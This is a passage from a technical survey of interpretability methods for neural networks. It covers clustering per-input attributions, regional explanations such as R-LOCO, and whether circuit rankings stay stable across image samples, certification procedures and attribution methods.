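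Mikołajczyk and colleagues then tested the effects of the black frame and the ruler by adding them to other images. Of 884 benign lesions, the network had called 31 malignant. With a black frame added to every picture, it called 228 malignant, an increase equal to 22% of the images. Adding a ruler changed the average prediction by only one or two percentage points, although it moved the prediction by about 20 points for a few images. The ruler group therefore seems to reflect how the photographs look more than what the network uses. GEBI addresses the position problem by including the images themselves in the clustering, but this means it can group two pictures because they look alike to a person.

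Hinns and Martens avoid the position problem by averaging heat over named parts of the image. The analyst can then sort or filter images by the parts they contain. There are two ways to average the heat of a part that appears in only a few images. *Relative* aggregation averages over only the images that contain the part, while *absolute* aggregation averages over all images and counts the heat as zero where the part is absent. Suppose a watermark has an average heat of 0.5 in the 20 images out of 100 that carry it, and the mane has 0.2 in all 100. The watermark ranks first by relative aggregation (0.5 against 0.2) but second by absolute aggregation (0.1 against 0.2). Relative aggregation is therefore better for finding a rare shortcut, though its average for a rare part is based on few images.

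To test the method, Hinns and Martens added a watermark to a random corner of some zebra photographs and then trained networks to tell horses from zebras. They varied the share of watermarked zebras between networks and compared the heat on the watermark with the heat on eleven parts of the animal. Once 15% of the training zebras had a watermark, the heat on it stood out clearly in the tables. Accuracy revealed the networks' reliance on the watermark only at much higher shares. Adding watermarks to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 points at a share of 25%, and by 50 points for the networks that had learned nothing but the watermark.

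All the test images behind these tables carried a watermark, and the 15% refers only to training images. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the tables would work if only 15% of the images under study had one. "Watermark" was also on the list of parts from the start. People would be unlikely to list "padding", but SpRAy found it because it doesn't need a list. Heatmap clusters are therefore useful for finding suspicious features, and named parts for then measuring how much a known feature matters.

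Hinns and Martens also used a collection of action photographs in which each action has a typical background, such as rock walls for climbing. They trained one network on these and another on a more varied mix, then examined three actions. The person was the most influential part in only one of the six resulting tables. However, the network with more varied training gave the person more weight for all three actions, and generally gave less to rock and water. They could see this difference without a test set of unusual backgrounds, and such test sets are often unavailable.

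### Clustering rankings

Position causes no trouble in tabular data, where each column keeps its meaning. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, use this in GAM (global attribution mapping), which treats each input's scores as a ranking with weights. It takes absolute values and rescales them to add up to 1. If inputs $x$ and $x'$ give feature $i$ the weights $p_i$ and $q_i$, the distance between their rankings is

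$$d(x,x')=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in opposite order}} w_i\,w_j,\qquad w_i=p_i\,q_i,$$

where the sum runs over pairs of features that the two inputs rank in opposite orders. Take an input with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Swapping its top two features gives a distance of 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. Disagreements about important features therefore count for much more.

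GAM then sorts the inputs into $K$ groups. It represents each group by its *medoid*, the actual input whose ranking is closest overall to the others in the group. GAM outputs a short list of rankings, each with the share of inputs it describes. SpRAy shows an analyst what kinds of heatmap exist, and GAM adds these rankings and shares.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked the shares on artificial data with two features. For half of the inputs only feature A was informative, and for the rest only feature B was. Using scores from LIME, GAM divided 2,000 test inputs into groups of 953 and 1,047, and the informative feature had more than 90% of the weight in each group. When A was informative for 75% of inputs, GAM estimated its share at 72%. But the shares depended heavily on the attribution method. With Integrated Gradients, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members, which matches neither the even split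 nor the 75% split, even though Ibrahim and colleagues had searched for a neutral baseline.

The distance formula can also make sharp disagreements look small, because it multiplies the two inputs' weights. Inputs with weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) are 0.058 apart. The medoids in the first experiment, (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95), disagree far more but are only 0.003 apart. This does no harm with two features, since inputs that rank them in the same order are at distance zero. With many features, it could group inputs that depend on entirely different features. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend an alternative distance for larger datasets, but it multiplies the weights in the same way.

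The analyst also has to choose $K$. GAM uses the silhouette score to guide this choice, which compares how close inputs are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group. On the Iris flower dataset, the score was 0.95 for three groups, 0.78 for four and 0.65 for two, so three was best. Those three groups matched the three species except for one flower, so in this case grouping the attributions nearly reproduced the class labels.

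The answer was less clear for a network that classified mushrooms as poisonous or safe. GAM reported three groups, with the colour of the spore print ranked first for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest. But on average the groups shared eight of their top ten features. One could call this three strategies or one strategy with small variations, and no score can determine which description is right. SpRAy's eigengap and GEBI's "elbow" rule, which finds the point where adding groups stops helping much, have the same limitation. They show how many groups fit the scores well, but not how different two groups must be to count as separate strategies.

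### Units that separate groups within a class

The same idea can be applied to hidden units, but clustering works badly if thousands of irrelevant units outweigh a few useful ones. Choosing the units with the highest average scores for a class doesn't solve this. Suppose one unit scores 1 on every goldfish photograph, and another scores 1 on shoals and 0 on single fish. If half of the photographs show shoals, the averages are 1 and 0.5. The first unit ranks higher, although only the second distinguishes shoals from single fish.

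In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) instead look for the smallest set of units that contains all of a layer's information about the class score. A unit belongs to the set only if its activation helps to predict the score even when the activations of all the layer's other units are known. To test this, they create a fake copy of each unit's activations that has the same statistical relationship to the other units but no link of its own to the score. They keep the units that clearly outperform their copies, which limits the expected share of wrongly chosen units. They then cluster the images by their activations on the chosen units.

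In Inception-v3, this procedure picked out unit 322 in one of the later layers for the class "goldfish". The unit was active for one group of images and inactive for another. The example images show a single fish in one group and a shoal in the other. For "bee", unit 305 separated photographs of a single bee from photographs dominated by flowers. Neither unit was among the most active for its class, so a ranking by average activation would have missed both.

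Average activation is the crudest kind of attribution score, and Vu and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with a better one. Their argument should apply to other scores, because any average favours units that behave the same way across the class. They also didn't ablate unit 322 to test whether the network then failed on only one group of goldfish. The example shows that the unit's activity differs between the groups and carries information about the class score, but it doesn't show that the network recognises single fish and shoals in different ways.

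They tested that idea more directly by training a small network to recognise the ten digits, then retraining it only to label digits as even or odd. Such a network probably still recognises a 2 and a 4 separately before labelling both even. The groups found from the chosen units matched the original digits best when the analyst asked for five groups, the number of even digits. The match was worse for a network trained only to tell even from odd, as it should be if the groups reflect the network and not just the images. In a larger network that sorted photographs into animals and objects, the right number of groups was much less obvious.

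The most useful result came from CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the test data, 60.6% of its positive predictions were correct. Vu and colleagues found one group of 180 positive predictions that were 91.3% correct and another of 150 that were only 36.7% correct. With 150 cases, sampling error is about 8 points either way, too small to explain the gap. In the unreliable group, the heatmaps tended to highlight areas outside the lungs. A hospital could use these groups to decide which positive predictions to recheck, even without knowing exactly what the network was responding to.

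### Prevalence, reliability and misclassified images

Groups are easier to interpret if each has a visible pattern attached. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, start by finding such patterns for one class. They collect the activations of the last layer before the class scores in a table $A$, with one row per image, and approximate it as

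$$A\approx UV^{\top},\qquad U\ge 0,\ V\ge 0.$$

Each column of $V$ is a *concept*, a pattern of activation across units, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept an image contains. Neither table can have negative entries, so an image is a sum of concepts that never cancel one another.

The class score is a weighted sum of this layer's activations. If $w$ holds the weights for the class, and an image contains an amount $u_i$ of concept $v_i$, that concept contributes

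$$\varphi_i=u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$$

to the score. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives exactly this value. Fel and colleagues then describe each concept with two numbers. Its *prevalence* is how often it is the most important concept for an image, and its *reliability* is the network's accuracy on the images where it comes first.

The lemon images yielded four concepts: the texture of the peel, the wedge shape of a slice, a pile of round yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. Peel texture ranked first in 90% of the images. When the pile of round yellow objects ranked first, the network was right only 40% of the time.

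If $p_i$ and $r_i$ are the prevalence and reliability of concept $i$ over all images of a class, accuracy on the class is $\sum_i p_i r_i$. A poor strategy can therefore stay hidden if it is rare. If the pile concept led in 3% of lemon images, its failures would lower the class's accuracy by only 1.8 points. Reliability is also a noisy figure for rare concepts. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so the three less prevalent lemon concepts would share about 130. With 43 images each, a measured reliability of 40% could easily be off by 15 points. Low reliability also doesn't prove that the concept causes the errors. Piles of lemons may be hard to recognise because the peel is too small to see, and the pile concept may lead only because nothing better is available.

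The *strategic cluster graph* shows each image as a dot, coloured by its most important concept. A technique called UMAP places images close together if their lists of concept importances are similar. The graph for espresso has regions for foam, latte art, the cup's handle, transparent cups and the coffee itself. In the ResNet-50 used here, the concepts come from a layer that has already averaged over positions, so a handle on the left and a handle on the right count as the same concept. The method therefore avoids SpRAy's position problem without needing a list of names. The analyst still chooses how many concepts to extract, and a larger number might split "peel texture" into several.

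Fel and colleagues also used the graph to explain mistakes. The network had labelled an orange as a lemon, with peel texture as the leading concept, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because its structure resembled a wedge. A class-level ranking would have explained both mistakes by peel texture, which makes no sense for the roof. The explanation of the orange is incomplete, however, because peel texture presumably contributes to the orange score too. Explaining why the lemon score was higher would require breaking down the difference between the two scores, using $w_{\text{lemon}}-w_{\text{orange}}$ in place of $w$.

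### When the per-input scores are the problem

SpRAy and GAM take the scores for individual inputs as given. *Regional Explanations* questions that step by proving that local Shapley values (Shapley values for a single prediction) can credit features that played no part in the prediction. One of its examples is a function that switches between two formulas:

$$f=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2 & \text{if } X_6\le 0,\\ X_3+X_4 & \text{if } X_6>0.\end{cases}$$

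The six inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and $X_5$ has no effect on the output. When $X_6$ is negative, changing $X_3$ has no effect either, but the Shapley value of $X_3$ is still $\tfrac{x_3}{4}$. This is because a Shapley value averages over the orders in which features are revealed, and $X_3$ is revealed before $X_6$ in half of them. In those orders, there is still a 50% chance that the second formula applies, so learning $X_3$ shifts the expected output by $\tfrac{x_3}{2}$. The average over all orders is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{x_3}{2}=\tfrac{x_3}{4}$. The same reasoning gives $\tfrac{3x_1}{4}$ for $X_1$. The table shows the calculation for one input.

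| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Role in this prediction | added | added | none | none | switch |
| Local Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.225 | −0.2 | 0.15 |

The two irrelevant features rank above $X_1$ by absolute value. LIME has a similar problem because it samples random points around the input, and any with a positive $X_6$ bring the second formula into the fit.

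The Shapley values in the table are calculated correctly. They compare the input with an average one, for which $X_3$ has an even chance of mattering. They are misleading only if one reads them as a list of the features the model used for this prediction. People often read them that way, and a clustering method that uses them as such a list may group inputs by features the model did not use.

The proposed alternative, R-LOCO (regional leave-out-covariates), has four steps.

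1. For each feature $j$, fit a model $f_{-j}$ that predicts the output without it.
2. For each input, record how much worse the prediction is without the feature: $\Delta_j=V(f)-V(f_{-j})$, where $V$ measures how good a prediction is.
3. Cluster the inputs by their lists of $\Delta$ values, and average the values within each group.
4. Assign any new input to the group whose members are nearest to it, and report that group's averages as its explanation.

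In the example, $f_{-3}$ still has access to $X_6$ and predicts perfectly whenever $X_6$ is negative, so $X_3$ gets a score of zero for those inputs. Leaving out one feature at a time removes the false credit. Averaging over the group deals with the problem Koenen and Wright described, where features score near zero because their values are close to the baseline. Measured by squared error, the score for $X_1$ is $x_1^2$, which is tiny for an input where $x_1$ is 0.05, but the average over the group is 1/3.

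In 50 runs with this function, R-LOCO's top two features included 97% of the active ones (not counting the switch), compared with 41% for Shapley values and 53% for LIME. The formulas above imply that exact Shapley values would find about 80%, so much of their shortfall seems to come from estimation or other details of the experiment. The comparison didn't include $\Delta$ scores without clustering, so we can't tell how much of R-LOCO's advantage comes from the groups. On a harder function with interactions, R-LOCO found 67% of the active features and the other two methods found 44%. R-LOCO found 94% with the true groups, so its main difficulty was finding the right groups.

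R-LOCO best withstands the objection about the number of groups. On the switching function, its results stayed between 96% and 98% with 2, 4, 8 or 20 groups. Splitting a true group in two does little harm because both halves get nearly the same averages. Merging two true groups does more harm because each picks up the other's features in proportion to the other's share of the merged group. An analyst who is unsure is therefore better off asking for too many groups than too few, as long as each has enough members for a steady average. The spread of scores within a group can be used to check the grouping. It averaged 0.002 for R-LOCO's groups and 0.012 for groups formed from the raw inputs.

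Group size matters for the other methods too. GAM describes each group by one actual input instead of an average, so its ranking keeps some of that input's noise even in a large group. In the skin-lesion test, an average over SpRAy's group of four images would have meant very little.

R-LOCO can still miss a division between groups. If $f=X_2$ when $X_1$ is positive and $f=-X_2$ when it is negative, $X_2$ has opposite effects in the two groups. But leaving out either feature increases the squared error by $x_2^2$ in both groups, so the scores are identical and the clustering can't separate them. Adding the signed error to the list of scores solves this. GAM has the same problem because it discards signs before it compares rankings.

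*Regional Explanations* also tests R-LOCO on real tables of diabetes and California housing data, by masking the features that each method ranked highest and measuring how much performance dropped. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it did best for the top three features, after which another regional method was slightly ahead. On the diabetes data, clustering SHAP values and averaging them within each cluster did no better than ordinary SHAP. This is a reason for caution about any method that clusters local attributions, though one small table of patients is not strong evidence about image heatmaps.

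Nobody has shown that R-LOCO works for images. One would learn almost nothing from training a new model without a given pixel, since the neighbouring pixels contain nearly the same information. Gevaert and colleagues' objection to retraining applies even to tabular data when features are correlated. Ablating hidden units would avoid retraining and produce a similar table of losses to cluster, but the published tests don't include this.

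Other recent work defines its regions differently. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions where different explanation methods agree. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, 2026) finds a neighbourhood around one input where behaviour is stable, rather than dividing up the whole dataset. It measures importance there across all the models that fit almost equally well. The result depends less on which model someone trained, so it is less suitable for explaining one particular network.

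## Whether a ranking survives a change of example images

Every ranking for a class or a group is computed from particular images. Different photographs of goldfish would give slightly different scores, and units near the cut-off could swap places. This matters if the ranking is supposed to describe how a network recognises goldfish in general, not just how it processed 50 particular photographs.

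A researcher can test this by computing the ranking again on new images, with the same trained network, attribution method and class, and comparing the two rankings. Replacing one photograph out of 50 is a mild test, replacing all 50 is a harder one, and replacing them with photographs of a different kind is harder still.

### Measuring the overlap

Most studies compare only the top of each ranking, meaning the set of units or connections that a method keeps. The usual measure is *Jaccard overlap*, also called IoU (intersection over union):

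$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The overlap between two sets is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If two lists of 20 units share 15, they contain 25 different units between them, so their overlap is 15/25 = 0.6. This is lower than the fraction of each list that is shared, which is three quarters.

Long lists also overlap by chance. If each list keeps a random fraction $K$ of all units, a given unit is in both lists with probability $K^2$ and in at least one with probability $2K-K^2$. The overlap is therefore about

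$$\frac{K^2}{2K-K^2}=\frac{K}{2-K}.$$

| Share of units kept | Overlap of two random lists | Lowest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (20 of 512) | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 33.6% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.40 |

An overlap of 0.6 is strong agreement between two lists of 20 units out of 512, but it is barely better than chance between two lists that each keep 70% of the units.

A ranking for a different class is a better comparison than a random list, because some units matter for nearly every class. Two rankings that both include those units will overlap more than random lists do, even if they agree on nothing specific to the class.

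Jaccard overlap also ignores the order within each list. If the units in 20th and 21st place swap, the overlap between the two top-20 lists falls from 1 to 0.90, the same drop as if the top unit had left the list. A high overlap also doesn't show that a ranking is correct. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that a method could get a perfect score by returning the same circuit for every task.

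### Twenty circuits for each class

Żukowska and colleagues ran the harder test on vision transformers, drawing a new sample of photographs for each run. Their search compares each photograph with a copy that lacks the object. They ran it 20 times for each of ten ImageNet classes, each time on 128 randomly chosen photographs that the network had classified correctly. Each class has at most 1,300 training photographs, so two samples from the same class share roughly a tenth of their images.

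Circuits for the same class typically had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 75% to 89% of their connections. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.05 or less in ViT-B, where the circuits kept fewer than a tenth of the connections.

In CLIP, circuits for the Pembroke corgi also overlapped more with each other than with circuits for any other class. They overlapped next most with circuits for similar classes, such as the Cardigan corgi, and much less with those for "revolver" and "tench" (a fish). Likewise, the revolver circuits were closest to those for rifles. The overlap within a class therefore does not consist only of connections that the network uses for everything.

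Across the ten classes, 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class. This percentage presumably excludes connections that never appeared, because a single circuit is much smaller than a third of the network. It is lower than the overlap between two circuits because each of the 20 runs can add connections that no other run found.

Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs. One possible reason is that several heads carry similar information, so the search keeps one head in some runs and another in others.

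Żukowska and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 8, 16, 32 and 64 photographs per run, and the overlap rose with every increase up to 128. Sampling noise would produce this pattern, since an average over 128 images has a quarter of the noise of an average over 8. A ranking made from only a few images is therefore the least likely to hold for new ones.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to redundancy, meaning that several partly different circuits can do the same job. That may be right, but the effect of sample size suggests it isn't the whole explanation. Using more images would reduce disagreement caused by noise but not disagreement caused by redundancy. The overlap was still rising at 128 images, so the experiment doesn't show how much disagreement would remain with 1,000. The search procedure probably contributes too. It removes connections one at a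 time, and each decision depends on the earlier ones, so one different early choice can lead to many more.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that different circuits can do the same job. In a typographic attack, writing a word such as "church" on an image makes CLIP label the image with that word instead of the object. The researchers found 20 circuits for each of 13 such words. They weakened the signal that the text adds along a circuit's connections until the attack succeeded 90% less often. With large text, this lowered average accuracy on clean images only from 57.0% to 55.8%. For any one word, the accuracies varied by about 6 points, but the unaltered network's accuracy varied just as much between batches of test images, so the choice of circuit seems to have made little difference.

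### How Certified Circuits works

A researcher with only one set of images can still find out which units depend on a few of them. *Certified Circuits* does this by deleting images at random. Its main experiments rank 3,840 channels from four points in ResNet-101, a convolutional network.

1. Collect 50 images of one class.
2. Delete each image with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20.
3. Run an ordinary ranking method on the remaining images, and keep the top fraction of channels at each of the four points.
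4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times, and count how often each channel makes the list.
5. Put a channel in the circuit if it made the list in more than 95% of trials, and rule it out if it made the list in fewer than 5%. For anything in between, abstain, which also leaves the channel out of the circuit.

Step 5 includes a statistical correction because 1,000 trials give only an estimate of how often a channel would be chosen. The correction accounts for the procedure making 3,840 such decisions at once.

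The network processes each image once, and each of the 1,000 trials combines the stored scores of the images that remain. This takes 2.4 seconds for one class, compared with about 1,007 seconds for rerunning the ordinary ranking from scratch in every trial and 1 second for running it once. Anyone who already has a table of per-input scores can therefore check the ranking's stability with almost no extra computation.

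The guarantee concerns *edits*, where one edit adds, removes or replaces one image. If the deletion probability is $p$ and the threshold is $\tau$, the number of edits covered is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, which rounds down to 1.

To see why the formula holds, suppose someone replaces one image. The procedure deletes that image anyway in 60% of trials, so the replacement can affect at most 40% of them. A channel that made the list in 95% of trials must still make it in at least 55%, which is a majority. If someone replaces two images, only 36% of trials (0.6 × 0.6) are sure to be unaffected, so the channel's share could fall to 31% and it could lose its majority. In general, $r$ edits leave at least $p^r$ of the trials unaffected, so the channel keeps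 its majority as long as $p^r$ is at least $1.5-\tau$.

This argument shows that the channel keeps its majority, but not that it stays in the circuit. Suppose a channel makes the list in 96% of trials, and one photograph is then replaced with a very unusual one. The new photograph could keep the channel off the list in every trial that includes it, reducing the channel's share to 56%. That is still a majority, but the procedure would abstain and leave the channel out. The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that certified decisions stay the same after an edit, but its proof shows only that the majority stays the same.

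A guarantee for one edit out of 50 is also much weaker than a guarantee for new images. Stricter settings cover more edits but leave fewer images in each trial. If each trial keeps an average of $m$ of the $n$ images, the formula covers at most about $0.69\,n/m$ edits, whatever the threshold. Covering the replacement of all $n$ images would therefore require trials that average less than one image. No useful setting can guarantee that a circuit survives an entirely new sample, so that has to be tested by experiment.

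More images allow more guaranteed edits. With 1,000 images per class, the procedure could delete 99% of them in each trial, keep about 10, and guarantee 59 edits. The resulting circuits were more accurate than the ordinary ones on every test collection. With only 50 images, the procedure abstained on at least half of the channels when set to guarantee more than about three edits, and accuracy dropped sharply.

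### Why the certified circuits score so well

*Certified Circuits* also reports that its circuits are smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. The researchers made circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, set every channel outside each circuit to zero and measured how often the reduced network gave the right label. The ordinary circuits come from a single ranking on all 50 images. The table gives the highest accuracy for each kind across all circuit sizes, with the share of channels kept in brackets.

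| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C (blurred images) | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and weather) | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| ImageNet-O (objects from outside the 1,000 classes) | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

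The test images in the first row are the same 50 per class that produced the circuits, so that row doesn't measure performance on new images. The other rows use different or altered images. In those rows, the certified circuit's lead over the ordinary one is larger than in the first, except on ImageNet-O, where it is only 5 points.

Surprisingly, a third of a network's channels recognised a class better than the whole network, perhaps because of how the test counts correct answers. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The full network has no such advantage, because it has to choose between 1,000 classes for every image.

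Less extreme circuits can also benefit, because setting channels to zero can remove evidence for rival classes and make the network more likely to predict the circuit's own label. Hada and colleagues used masks to force a prediction deliberately in a similar way. *Certified Circuits* illustrates its method with the class "African crocodile", where the certified circuit keeps a channel that responds to teeth and drops one that responds to birds, which the paper treats as a misleading cue. But if a photograph shows both a crocodile and a bird, the bird channel may be correct evidence for a different label, and removing it would raise the crocodile score without making the network better at recognising crocodiles.

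By a rough calculation, the test could miss hundreds of wrong labels. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 of each class. A network that is 78% accurate gives each label to 50 images on average, about 39 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly. Suppose a crocodile circuit correctly labels 95% of the crocodile images but also labels 1% of all other images "crocodile". It would then give that label to about 547 images, about 500 of them incorrectly, and its score in the table would still be 95%.

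The paper and its appendices don't include the obvious control, which is to run each circuit on images of other classes and count the false positives. Bau and colleagues included such a control in their ablation experiments by mixing images of ski resorts with an equal number of other scenes. Their reduced network did slightly worse than the full one.

Two of the shifted collections hint at what a control would find. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O from photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, keeping only those to which a ResNet-50 confidently gave one of the 1,000 labels. For example, the collection includes images of *T. rex*, for which the nearest ImageNet class is "triceratops". No ImageNet label is correct for these images, so the "accuracy" in the last row apparently measures how often a network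 repeats the ResNet-50's mistake. If so, the 98% is a false-alarm rate, and the certified circuits give the wrong label more often than the full network does.

ImageNet-A contains images that belong to ImageNet classes and were chosen because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. ResNet-101 classifies 7% correctly, but the certified circuits taken from it score 94%. A strong tendency to answer with the circuit's own class would explain a score above the human estimate more easily than better image recognition would.

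The gain from certification also depends on how channels are scored. The table's results come from a gradient-based relevance score, which measures a channel's effect on the output. The researchers also tried ranking channels by how active they were and by their average rank across images. With these scores, certification raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by only one or two points. A relevance score may be able to separate channels that support a class from channels that support its rivals, which activity alone can't do. If so, the gains are largest where the method is best at removing the rivals' channels. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points even with the relevance score.

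A control circuit made by majority vote, which kept every channel chosen in more than half of the same 1,000 trials, was clearly less accurate than the certified circuit, so the 95% threshold adds something beyond averaging over many trials. For "digital watch", the channels that passed the 95% threshold responded to watch faces and dials, while those that fell between the two thresholds responded mostly to hands and wrists. These results suggest that the procedure finds features closely tied to the object, even if the accuracy figures exaggerate how well a circuit recognises it.

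The same procedure worked in GPT-2 Small, where a circuit that always gave the same answer would fail the test. In one task, for example, the model must finish a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the names change from prompt to prompt. On standard prompts, the certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones (100%) with 38% to 75% fewer connections, depending on the task. On a harder version of the names task with distracting clauses, the full model scored 79%, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%. The certified circuit's gain over the ordinary one can't come from a fixed answer, but it is only about six prompts out of 100.

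Żukowska and colleagues ran a partial control for class circuits in vision transformers. They too measured a circuit's accuracy on its own class, but they also merged the circuits of two classes and tested the result on images of both. A network that always predicted the same class would get at most half of these images right. The merged circuits could distinguish the two classes without further training, so their output does depend on the image. This test doesn't show how they would label an image of a third class.

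### Whether certified circuits depend less on the images

Certification is meant to produce a list that doesn't depend on a few images. *Certified Circuits* tests this most directly by repeating the search on the shifted collections and measuring how much the new circuits overlap with those from ImageNet. The certified circuits had a higher median overlap than the ordinary ones, and their overlap varied less from class to class. The improvement was largest on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, the overlap varied widely for both kinds of circuit, which is unsurprising if those images don't show the class at all.

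This is much stronger evidence than the guarantee, because all the images changed and not just one. However, OOD-CV covers only six of the classes, and there is no comparison between circuits for different classes. Each certified circuit keeps about a third of the channels, so the average channel belongs to about 34 of the 100 class circuits. Some of the overlap may therefore come from general-purpose channels that the procedure certifies for almost every class.

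The paper also reports an overlap of 0.973 between repeated runs, far above the chance level of 0.20 for circuits of this size. But these runs used the same 50 images and varied only which of them the procedure deleted in each trial. With 1,000 trials, the estimate of how often a channel makes the list is accurate to within a percentage point or two, so only channels very close to the 95% threshold can enter or leave the circuit between runs. The overlap therefore shows that 1,000 trials are enough, but not that 50 other photographs would give the same circuit.

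A direct test would be to certify one circuit from 50 photographs and another from 50 different photographs of the same class, then compare the two circuits. A typical ImageNet class has enough training images for about 25 sets of 50. Until someone runs this test, the evidence that certified circuits hold for new images of the same kind is indirect.

### Noise and real differences between images

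Two sets of images can produce different rankings because the samples are too small to give stable averages, or because the sets contain different kinds of images that the network handles differently. More images of the same kind would solve the first problem. The second reflects a real difference in the network's behavior, so a method that removes every unstable unit will remove some real features along with the noise.

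Certification can leave out a channel that matters for only some of the images. Suppose a channel needs an average score of 0.2 to make the list. Channel A scores 0.3 on each of 50 goldfish photographs. Channel B scores 1 on the 15 that show shoals and 0 on the other 35, so it also averages 0.3. Channel A makes the list in every trial, but B makes it in only about 88% of them, because the other trials happen to keep too few shoal photographs. The procedure therefore certifies A and abstains on B, even though B is decisive for 30% of the images and its average is well above the cut-off.

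The procedure could also make the opposite error and certify a background feature that all 50 photographs share, because random deletion can only expose features that appear in some of the images but not others.

Both kinds of disagreement also occur in language models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from newly generated sets of prompts had an average overlap of 0.79, but circuits from random resamples of one set had an overlap of only 0.56. The results are noisy partly because a connection's effect varies a lot between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation was about half the average effect even when they computed the effects exactly, and it was larger when they used the usual gradient approximation. Wu and colleagues reduced the noise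 with a better scoring method, which gave equal or higher overlap between samples of 1,000 prompts that shared one sentence pattern. However, they found a real difference between patterns in a task where GPT-2 Small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The patterns fell into two groups, and circuits for single prompts overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups, although a person would call it all one task.

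The same comparison would work for photographs. To test whether a network recognises albatrosses in flight differently from close-ups of their heads, one could compute a ranking from 50 photographs of each kind and measure the overlap between the two rankings. One would then repeatedly split the 100 photographs at random into two sets of 50 and measure the overlap each time. If the two kinds of photograph gave an overlap of 0.4 and the random splits nearly always gave 0.6 or more, the network would be using different features for each kind. If the random splits also gave about 0.4, sampling noise alone could explain the difference, and one would need more photographs to tell whether the features differ.

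## Whether a ranking survives a change of method or model

Random splits of the albatross photographs could show that a network uses different features for birds in flight than for close-ups of heads. But that test uses only one attribution method and one trained network. Suppose the rankings for the two kinds of photograph have an overlap of 0.4, and two attribution methods applied to the same photographs of birds in flight also produce rankings with an overlap of 0.4. Then changing the photographs alters the ranking no more than changing the method does. The same is true if adding a little noise to the photographs or retraining the network changes the ranking this much.

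### The same X-rays under two methods

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compares how much the heatmaps of three networks changed during training. It ranks networks rather than features, but anyone comparing two sets of images faces the same problem.

The networks started with weights learned from ImageNet and were then trained to sort chest X-rays into five classes. Training changed only the final layer for the first ten epochs (passes through the data) and all the layers for the next ten. Elangovan and Ting made heatmaps at epochs 8 and 19, kept the pixels that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the two regions.

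They did this with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two methods that add up the activation maps of the filters in a late layer, using gradients as weights. Grad-CAM++ gives each filter one weight for the whole image, while LayerCAM gives it a separate weight at every position.

| Class (weight in the average) | InceptionV3, LayerCAM | DenseNet201, LayerCAM | InceptionV3, Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201, Grad-CAM++ |
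|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (0.235) | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.622 | 0.816 |
| Pneumonia (0.087) | 0.774 | 0.711 | 0.606 | 0.677 |
| Tuberculosis (0.528) | 0.775 | 0.617 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| COVID-19 (0.089) | 0.720 | 0.825 | 0.404 | 0.818 |
| Lung opacity (0.062) | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| Weighted average | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.643 | 0.690 |

InceptionV3 looks more stable than DenseNet201 under LayerCAM, but less stable under Grad-CAM++. The third network, ResNet50V2, came last under both methods (0.519 and 0.383). Elangovan and Ting changed only the method, keeping the same trained networks, layer, threshold, class weights and 2,430 test images, so the reversal must come from the choice of method. All three networks had classified these images correctly at both epochs.

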